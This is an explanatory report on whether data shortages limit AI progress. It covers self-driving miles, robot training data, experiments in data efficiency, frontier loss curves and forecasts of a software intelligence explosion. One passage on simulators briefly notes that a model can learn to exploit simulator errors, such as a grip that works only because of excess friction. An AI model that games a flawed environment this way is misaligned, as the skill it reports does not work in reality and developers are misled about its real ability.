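Copying the software doesn't help with work whose results depend on the outside world. Patel's examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt involves real people, and the result may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun the 1948 Texas Senate race a thousand times with small changes to find out which of Lyndon Johnson's decisions won it. Learning without resets in a world that keeps changing is an unsolved problem in RL. Patel concludes that AI will need much better sample efficiency to do such work well, unless skills learned on other tasks transfer to it, as the labs are betting they will.

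Trading fits the list less well, because a small trade barely moves the market and a model can practise repeatedly on recorded prices. Those prices become unreliable for practice when the trades are large enough to change them. Markets also change, so a strategy that worked on ten years of old prices may fail on next year's.

A model can practice parts of the other jobs repeatedly. It can draft the same legal brief a thousand times while another model grades the drafts, or negotiate a contract against simulated opponents. It can't learn from this practice which brief would have persuaded a particular judge, but human lawyers rarely find that out either. They see each case decided once and learn much of their trade from written decisions and colleagues, so the fair question is whether a model can learn as much from the same few outcomes.

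### How many miles does a driver need?

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, which is 600 to 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million, according to Sina's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026). That is more than 330,000 times the teenager's practice. Waymo has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

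The ratio is a poor measure of how much data Waymo's software needed to learn to drive. The 300 million miles come from cars that could already drive themselves, so they mostly measure how much people have used the service. Waymo also aims for a higher standard than a new driver meets. In the areas where it operates, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

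Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a learner who drives 900 miles will almost certainly not have one in that time. Learners have to avoid crashes using what they already know about speed, weight and other people. But a company that wants evidence that its cars are safe has to measure how often they crash. At Waymo's rate, it takes about 15 million miles to observe even ten injury crashes. Some of the miles would therefore be necessary even if the software needed very little data to learn to drive.

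Simulation supplies the rare events. Waymo found that replaying recorded drives isn't enough, because the other cars in a recording don't react when the software brakes or swerves. Recorded prices have the same weakness for a large trader, whose orders would have moved them. Waymo therefore needs closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds, and says that this makes RL possible.

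Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. The simulator generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements the cars use to judge distance. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, such as going ahead instead of yielding. They can also create scenes the cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, so this one can replace some of the miles a company would otherwise have to drive, though Waymo doesn't say how many.

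### Is the car's computer too small?

Some people think driving systems are limited by the car's computer rather than by the learning method. The computer in Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it stores nothing else. The brain has about 3,000 times as many parameters, if each synapse counts as one.

The car's memory limits how many parameters the model can have, so the penalty for having too few parameters in the scaling formula discussed earlier stays fixed. More miles can reduce only the penalty for having too little data, and they help less as the small model approaches its limit. On this view, driving companies collect so many miles to make up for a small network, and a larger onboard computer would help them more than a better algorithm.

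Byrnes's test, described earlier, challenges this view. It allows a system a childhood's worth of experience followed by 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes rejects the replies that a known algorithm could pass the test but would need a network too big for a car, or would cost too much to train.

Waymo's training method supports Byrnes on the first point. Waymo trains large teacher models and uses them to train smaller ones that fit in the car. If a large model could learn to drive in 30 hours, Waymo could train one in a data centre, let it practise in simulation, and have a small model imitate it. The car's memory would still limit how well the small model drove, but Waymo wouldn't need many real miles to train it.

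Even optimists about existing methods don't claim that a system could learn to drive in a teenager's 30 hours. One defender of the size argument gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience, which is nearly 600 times as long. That system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

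Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though they run on small computers. But they also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, which a teenager lacks, and the comparison covers only five metropolitan areas. Memory may matter more for a car that has to drive anywhere using cameras alone. Limited memory probably explains part of why self-driving cars need so many miles of data, but it doesn't explain why a large model can't learn to drive from a few dozen hours.

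### Recording people for robots

Language models began with a stock of good public text that Epoch AI estimates at about 300 trillion tokens. Robots have no similar stock of data, so companies have to record people doing physical work (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person moves controls and the robot's arms follow, perhaps to fold a shirt. A computer records the camera images and the robot's joint positions at each moment, and the robot model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. These recordings are expert trajectories in the strict sense, and they match exactly what the robot can do. But each hour of recording requires a robot and a person, the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Chen adds in *Take Ten-Thousand*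 that the equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set and that operators suffered from fatigue and joint pain. Even so, China had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025.

Wearable devices can record a task without a robot. A worker does the task with their own hands while gloves and wrist trackers measure the movements. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Mecka AI is developing gloves that also measure force, such as how hard a person squeezes a glass.

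The cheapest way to collect robot training data is to film people at work with cameras on their heads. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a sewing-machine operator in a Chinese clothing factory who earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing one. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on an American start-up that pays gig workers for such videos and has three frontier AI labs as customers. But video doesn't record force or touch, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy what a human hand does.

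The data collections have become very large. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) covers one of the newest, and *HumanNet* (2026) and *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cover others.

| Collection | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Video used for EgoScale | 20,854 hours | Zheng and colleagues |
| Video used for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 robot model | More than 400,000 hours | 易 |
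| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 100,000 hours released, out of 1 million | O’Shei |
| HumanNet | 1 million hours | *HumanNet* |
| JD.com's planned collection | 10 million hours within two years | 易 |

Zheng and colleagues measured how much this kind of video helps robots learn. They trained a model to predict people's wrist and finger movements, then fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations of five delicate tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe. Four of the tasks had 100 demonstrations each and the fifth had 20. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the average share of a task the robot completed rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000, or about 9.5 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the robot would reach 95% at about 115,000 hours.

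This trend may not continue. 易 reports that GR00T 2, with more than 400,000 hours of data, raised progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. Those tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the trend. The main EgoScale experiments also used a robot hand with 22 movable joints, much like a human hand, and simpler hands may gain less from human video.

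### How many demonstrations for one more task?

Once a robot model has this kind of pretraining, it can learn a new task from a few examples. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) tested six pretrained robot models in simulation. The best, π0.5, succeeded 75% of the time across ten tasks after 25 demonstrations in total, or two or three per task. Its predecessor, π0, reached 63% with twice as many. With all 432 demonstrations, both succeeded about 97% of the time.

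The two models share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, so better pretraining apparently cut the need for demonstrations by more than half. However, the ten tasks that π0.5 learned were very similar, differing mainly in where the objects stood. Newer models also don't always learn more from a small number of demonstrations. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 did better at this than the newer N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four sets of tasks.

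Robots can then improve through practice instead of more demonstrations, even without a simulator. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained real robots on eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg and potting a pool ball. If the pretrained model couldn't do a task, they gave it demonstrations until it succeeded about 40% of the time or more. It then practised by RL, with a reward only for success, while a person stood by to correct its movements. After an average of 19 minutes of practice, the robots succeeded in 30 out of 30 test attempts on every task, compared with an average of 20.5 out of 30 for imitation alone. Thirty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, which is too high for most factories.

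These results count against the claim that every skill needs a large supply of demonstrations, at least for short manipulation tasks. They fit the weaker claim that every skill needs some human input, because people still supplied demonstrations or corrections, wrote a success test for each task, and put the objects back between many of the attempts.

Most of the data goes into pretraining, and nobody knows how much a general-purpose robot will need. An executive at Encord told Business Insider that a home robot would need five times the contents of YouTube. Encord prepares such data for robot companies, so it would benefit if this guess were right. An estimate in Inc. Russia's summary puts YouTube at 280,000 years of video, so five times that would be about 12 billion hours. JD.com plans to collect less than a thousandth of that amount.

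But little of this recording requires scarce experts, because millions of people can fold laundry or operate a sewing machine. Chinese suppliers sell data recorded without a robot for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so 10 million hours would cost roughly $140 million to $430 million. That is well below the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on RL environments in one year.

### What could better simulators change?

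Code and mathematics exist entirely inside a computer. A lab can copy the starting point exactly, run many attempts at once and check the result within minutes or hours. Computer use, driving and robotics lack some of these advantages, and a simulator can provide them only where it accurately predicts what would happen next.

| Field | What gets in the way of replay | What better simulators could do |
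|---|---|---|
| Office software | Live sites block bots and keep changing | Remove most of the problem |
| Driving | Traffic reacts, and dangerous events are rare | Supply most of the practice, but only part of the evidence of safety |
| Handling objects | Someone has to reset the scene, and force and soft materials are hard to model | Reduce the need for real practice, more for rigid objects than for cloth |
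| Lawsuits, elections and businesses | Results take years and depend on particular people | Help with parts of the job |

Office software is the easiest to simulate because it is already a program. As models get better at coding, copies of it should become cheaper and more accurate, and the remaining difficulty will be tasks that involve other people. In robotics, Tang and colleagues trained a model to operate robot arms in simulation without demonstrations. World Labs, a start-up that AMD plans to buy for $8.2 billion, says it can turn a few recordings into virtual environments for training. If it can do this for kitchens and workshops, robots could get much of their practice without anyone having to put the objects back.

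A learned simulator also needs data, but recordings of how traffic moves or how cloth folds don't have to show an expert doing the job. One simulator can also support practice in many skills. But it doesn't give robots the equivalent of the public text that language models started with, or enlarge a car's memory. It can also be wrong in ways that a model learns to exploit. For example, a robot might learn a grip that works only because the simulator has too much friction.

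Engineers can find that mistake by trying the grip on a real robot the same afternoon. A simulated election is much harder to correct. Its designers would have to predict how millions of voters respond to a campaign, and they could check their predictions against a real result only once every few years.

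## Is training becoming more data-efficient?

A simulator gives a model more practice but doesn't help it learn more from each attempt. Newer training methods may do so, but it is hard to tell because most estimates of progress in AI software measure compute efficiency rather than data efficiency. For example, Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that pretraining software becomes about three times as compute-efficient each year, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 64.

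Saving computation doesn't always save data. If a new design uses only a tenth of the model's parameters for each token, training takes roughly a tenth of the computing power but just as much text. A method can also use data more efficiently while requiring more computation. If a lab trains ten models on the same text and averages their predictions, the result is usually more accurate than any one model's predictions, but training takes ten times the computing power.

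Better data can also look like a better algorithm. If a lab replaces forum posts with textbooks, its model reaches a given score after training on fewer tokens, even if the learning method is the same. Outsiders who know only the score and the computing budget can't tell whether the data or the algorithm improved.

### Better recipes or better text?

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han tried to separate the two. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, came from a heavily filtered scrape of the wider web. Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly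 multiple-choice, and calculated how much less computation the newer versions needed to match the older ones.

At the largest compute budget tested, 10^19 operations, six years of improvements in data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is far less than the 44-fold gain you get by multiplying the separate gains from recipe and data. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in scores don't have to multiply as savings in computation, and here the savings overlapped a lot.

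The 12-fold figure also measures computation, not data. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model that needs a twelfth as much can have about 3.5 times fewer parameters and read about 3.5 times fewer tokens. But the makers of the newer dataset first collected a huge amount of text and threw much of it away. The gain in data efficiency may therefore be smaller if you count all the text they collected instead of only what the model reads.

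The small scale is the main reason for caution. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Small models have little capacity to spare, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones, but recipes may matter more at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that much of the model research in these years went into making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, which does little for a run this small. The choice of test also affects the results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English web pages.

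Even so, the result fits Millidge's 2025 argument that most algorithmic progress is data progress. Byrnes has also argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress in language models comes from better data and more efficient ways of doing the same calculations. On that view, the field has become more efficient without getting much closer to the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects someone to find.

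The experiment doesn't support Patel's claim about experts, though. Most of the datasets were selections from the same public web scrapes, and Patel and Han did not test purchased expert data or synthetic data. The 12-fold gain came mainly from researchers learning to extract and choose text better, as Greenblatt argued in the debate with Patel. Those gains can't continue indefinitely, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

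### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

A more direct test is to fix the amount of text and look for methods that learn more from it. Kim and colleagues did this with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. They chose this setting because spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while text on the web grows only about 3%.

Their stronger penalty on large weights let bigger models keep improving instead of memorising the text. Averaging the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble, brought a further gain of about the same size. The team trained each model on the same text, but with different random starting weights and in a different order. One explanation for the gain is that each model learns different patterns in the text, so together they cover more of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the team's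 estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

The team estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match both methods combined. That figure is a projection for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

The ensemble used much more computation than an ordinary run. An ordinary run with 600 million parameters made four passes through the text. If each of the five larger models made 16, as the team's rule for tuning ensembles implies, the ensemble took about 47 times as much computation (5 models × 2.3 times the parameters × 4 times the passes).

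Most of that compute goes to training the models rather than using them. The team distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model an eighth of the size, which kept 83% of the improvement. Even a model trained on the original text plus text written by an earlier model of the same size outperformed that earlier model.

Other researchers have since improved data efficiency further. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched ordinary training on a billion tokens. This tenfold saving took only a few weeks to reach, and later work in the same setting raised it to about 12.9-fold, partly by training each new model to learn from the previous one.

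These are real gains in sample efficiency from fairly old ideas, which suggests developers neglected them while text was plentiful. But the gains were measured on tiny datasets. Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the gains would persist with more data. A frontier model is trained on roughly ten thousand times as many tokens, and a company already spending billions of dollars on computing can't easily spend 47 times more. The gains are also small next to the gap in sample efficiency between models and people, which was at least several hundredfold even after adjusting for model size.

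Using more computation per example is more practical with expert data. A company's collection of bankers' workbooks is tiny compared with the web, so the company could train on it many more times or train several models on it. Kim and colleagues tested web text, so the saving for workbooks could be larger or smaller.

### Stretching a library with synthetic text

Another way to get more from a fixed set of documents is to have a model write new ones based on them. Developers already do this on a large scale. *WRAP++* (2026) notes that synthetic data made up 40% of the pretraining mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset includes about 2 trillion synthetic tokens. In the simplest version, the model rewrites one web page at a time, for example as questions and answers.

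Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to extract something that ordinary pretraining mostly misses, which is how documents relate to one another. Two articles about the same invention may share an idea that neither of them spells out. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, the method has these steps:

1. Pretrain a model on the real documents.
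2. Search the library for pairs of closely related documents.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from across the library, and have it write a large number of new ones.
5. Train a model on the real and synthetic documents together.

Yang and colleagues used this to train a model with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, and reported strong results with computation held equal. The new documents were more than paraphrases, because the model tended to pick out the central idea of its source and write something different around it. No outside teacher or expert added information, so whatever the model gained came from the original documents.

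*WRAP++* uses links between web pages to find pairs of related documents, such as two about Oppenheimer, and has a model write questions that require facts from both. Pairing documents at random brought little improvement, because the model had to invent connections between unrelated texts.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) went further in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* and began training on data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Their grids had 12 rows and 12 columns, each cell held one of ten values, and a small neural network with random weights determined each cell's next value from its neighbours. Because every sequence used a new rule, the language model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one, which is a kind of in-context learning.

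After 164 million tokens of this, the models went on to ordinary text. They predicted text better, with 4 to 6% lower perplexity in the main tests, and models without the extra stage needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. The grids worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The effect on reasoning was smaller. The model solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6% without the extra stage.

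Much of this gain may have come from comparing against a weak baseline. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and got a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then made the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training much smaller. Both models improved, but the one without the grids improved more, which closed the gap.

Stern and colleagues also found that the extra stage never beat using the same computation on ordinary text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. When they added the stage to the usual training, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. The models also lost most of what they had learned from the synthetic data once they were trained on language. The largest model had 881 million parameters, compared with 3 billion for Lee and colleagues,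 so larger models might still benefit. But the result is a good reason to doubt any claimed gain in data efficiency until someone has tuned the ordinary method equally well.

| Method | Saving in real text | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and a strong penalty on large weights | 2.1-fold | About 5 times an ordinary run |
| Five such models, averaged | 3.75-fold | About 47 times an ordinary run |
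| Slowrun ensemble | 10-fold | Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each |
| Cellular automata before text | Up to 1.6-fold, or none with better starting weights | A short extra stage |

The first three methods save data by using more computation. This is worthwhile for a company that has run out of useful text, but it doesn't make training cheaper.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so quickly in 2026?

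None of these experiments used a frontier model. Companies that train frontier models rarely publish anything comparable, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its models' pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each base model's log-perplexity on a fixed set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means a probability of about 47%.

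Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, followed on December 4 with a curve for the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Their loss has also fallen over time, but Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because the companies use different data and units.

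In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

Part of the explanation could be that OpenAI's research had been delayed. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats this as the leading hypothesis. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply its new methods, in a few increasingly large runs, to computing power it hadn't been able to use well before.

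thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The sevenfold speedup is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because progress before it was close to a standstill. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 in March 2023. Steady improvement from there to 0.76 in autumn 2026 would have been about 0.04 a year, only twice the slow rate that Cotra and Denain measured.

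OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It doesn't say how much came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, so automation could account for more of the next improvement than of this one.

Evidence of AI assistance is stronger at Anthropic, though it doesn't come from the company's loss curve. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI. AI systems could have contributed by finding more data-efficient methods, but they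 could equally have done so by writing code faster or building more RL environments.

The measurement could also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so GPT-4o would look worse than it was unless the measurement corrected for this. That could have hidden some progress in the early years and made the later speedup look larger. It wouldn't explain why loss fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

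Toby Ord raises a more serious worry. He notes that OpenAI measures loss on code and that newer models train more heavily on code, so a model could get much better at predicting OpenAI's software without improving as much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for this problem by measuring how well 19 open-weight reasoning models predicted web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. Models that predicted one kind of data well generally predicted the others well too. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says its held-out dataset is small.

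On balance, gw's explanation seems the most plausible for most of the change. It involves both better methods and more computation, so it leaves open whether the newer models needed less data.

### Could the same curve come from using more data?

A loss curve shows how well each model predicts, but not how much text it was trained on. OpenAI could have lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 by training on several times as much text, by training larger models on the same text, or by finding a method that lets models learn more from each token. Only the last is clearly a gain in sample efficiency, and the loss curve would look the same in all three cases.

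Converting the fall into an equivalent amount of computation or data requires knowing the lowest loss that any model could reach, because some of the text is unpredictable. OpenAI says that it doesn't know this floor. In the scaling law discussed earlier, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.18, using the corrected constants. If those constants held for OpenAI's code, the rise in computation needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 would be:

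| Assumed floor | Rise in computation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 40-fold |

A 13-fold rise in training compute, split in the usual way, means about 3.5 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. In that case, OpenAI's entire improvement would have come from more data, with no gain in sample efficiency. If OpenAI used the same text as before, the improvement would have come from larger models or better methods. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth without token counts.

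IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, says that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That still leaves a wide range of possible dataset sizes, because a company could use 10^26 operations to train a model with 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or one with 170 billion parameters on 100 trillion.

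The loss curves also leave out reinforcement learning, where companies use most of the expert tasks they buy. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

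GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Among the open-weight models Ivanov studied, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the overall capability of the best open-weight models. So roughly half of the recent progress in those models would not show up on a loss curve.

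These comparisons don't show that RL has become more sample-efficient either. A lab can get a better model from RL by buying more tasks, running more rollouts per task, or learning more from each rollout. Outsiders can't tell which of these improved a model unless the lab publishes how many tasks and rollouts each generation of models needed to reach the same score.

The better evidence that models need less data to learn a new skill comes from smaller systems, such as EfficientZero V2 and the robot model π0.5, for which researchers publish the amount of training data. Progress has been uneven even among smaller systems, for example in NVIDIA's robot models.

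## Could a shortage of data stop AI from automating AI research?

Forecasters care more about data shortages in AI research than in any other field, because AI systems that could do the research might find a method that learns from as few examples as people do. Every other field would then need far less expert data, so AI companies would have to overcome the shortage only in AI research.

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without much new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, but only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than improvements become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs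 experiments* argues that the data and assumptions behind this debate are weaker than most people realise.

### How much of the research must AI do?

In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that a shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records show research taste, the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly, a company may need separate data for most parts of the job. It could record its researchers' screens or build practice environments for each kind of task.

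AI can speed up research before it masters every part of it, though. Forethought dates the start of the explosion from "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, using no AI developed after 2020. AI could reach parity while still learning much less efficiently than people, because it is faster, has broader knowledge and can run as many copies. In practice the company would use both, and people could keep doing the tasks for which there is little data.

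Forethought guesses that people and AI together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). AI progress as a whole, which also depends on hardware, would be about twice as fast.

The tenfold figure depends on how much of the work people still do. If they do a tenth of it and AI does the rest instantly, research labour increases at most tenfold. If they do 30%, the limit is 3.3-fold, and software improves only 1.8 times as fast. John Schulman made a similar point when he told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times as productive, because its weak spots slow the rest of the work. Missing data for a few skills could therefore slow research a lot even if AI did most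 of the work.

### Data better than the best human work

So far, AI companies have improved their data by bringing it closer to the best human work, for example by paying experts or having models rebuild software that experts wrote. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a company can easily get from experts or from things experts have made.

Once AI is better than human experts, copying them no longer helps. A company would have to create examples better than any that exist. It could have a model work on a research problem for a very long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. But these long runs use computing power the company also needs for experiments.

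Models can exceed the ceiling because an expert can set a problem that nobody has solved and still recognise a correct solution. This is how OpenAI's models could go beyond human mathematicians. Forethought also points out that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, though that may have had little to do with better data.

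### New techniques without textbooks

Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If an AI system doing research invented a replacement, at first there would be only one paper about it and perhaps some code. A model that needs many examples to learn would understand the replacement less well, so AI could fall behind human researchers on a technique it had just invented, even if it matched them on the Transformer.

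Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". The AI company could have AI write a large and varied body of material about the new technique, although models often learn less well from such material than from human writing. It could also develop better learning methods. Or it could avoid promising techniques that are hard for its models to use, which would slow progress too.

The size of the tax would depend on how new the technique is. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, was an important improvement, but someone who understands ordinary Transformers already knows most of what they need to use it. Existing human writing would cover most of what there is to know about a similar invention. It would be much less useful for a system that didn't use neural networks.

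People also have to learn new techniques from scratch, because no one is an expert in them yet. A model can read everything written about a new technique in a day, and thousands of copies can practise it at once. Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better than people at learning new techniques, but not early in an intelligence explosion.

### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought argues that both problems would make each step of progress take longer, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. In its example, AI without a data bottleneck would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, those steps might take six months and one and a half months. Both are 50% longer, but the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

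This works because the handicap is the same at both steps. To see how much that matters, suppose there are four steps, and each would normally take half as long as the one before.

| Effect of the data shortage | Length of the four steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11.3 |
| The first step takes three times as long and the others are unaffected | 12, 2, 1, 0.5 | 15.5 |
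| The handicap starts at 1.5 and grows by half at each step | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 16.4 |
| The handicap starts at 1.5 and doubles at each step | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 |

Progress stops accelerating only in the last case, where the handicap grows as fast as the steps would have shrunk. If each step would have been half as long as the last, the handicap has to double at each step. If each step would have been only 10% shorter, the handicap has to grow by only 11%. Forethought's argument is therefore strong if progress would otherwise have accelerated sharply, but weak if it would barely have accelerated.

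There are two reasons to expect the handicap to grow for a while. The first new techniques will probably resemble the Transformer, so much of the human writing will still apply, but little of it may apply after a few more inventions. Experts can also check work slightly better than their own more easily than work far beyond them, so good graders may become harder to build as AI's work improves. The first problem can't get worse once none of the old writing is relevant, but the grading problem has no obvious limit.

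The handicap could also shrink. Forethought thinks the paradigm tax disappears once AI has learning methods good enough to master techniques that don't appear in human writing. Progress would then look more like the third row of the table, with a long delay at the start and a normal pace afterwards.

Forethought also considers a model in which data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling. Past trends would then already include the resulting slowdown, and progress would accelerate more than expected once AI had passed the ceiling. This prediction assumes that the difficulty stops growing at the ceiling, which is doubtful if checking gets harder too. Forethought thinks a single jump in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely.

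On its central estimate, Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. That guess depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In the table, a handicap that grows by half at each step more than doubles the total time, even though progress still accelerates. The guess also covers only the explosion itself, and Forethought gives no figure for how long missing data might delay its start.

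Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It concedes that computing power poses a related problem, because some software improvements work better in larger training runs, and a company couldn't keep enlarging those runs without new hardware. If software would have improved only half as fast without growing training runs, the estimate used to judge whether progress accelerates would also halve. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent an explosion in AI progress.

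A commenter on Forethought's essay raised a different objection. Research taste goes out of date as the field moves, so an AI researcher has to keep learning it from a few recent results. If AI can't do that until it learns about as efficiently as people, then sample efficiency is a requirement for the explosion rather than one of its products. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that people would continue to do such tasks at parity, but this works only if their share of the research stays small.

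### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first has to master research. Research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of what researchers know isn't written down, and some of what an AI researcher would need to know depends on studies that nobody has done.

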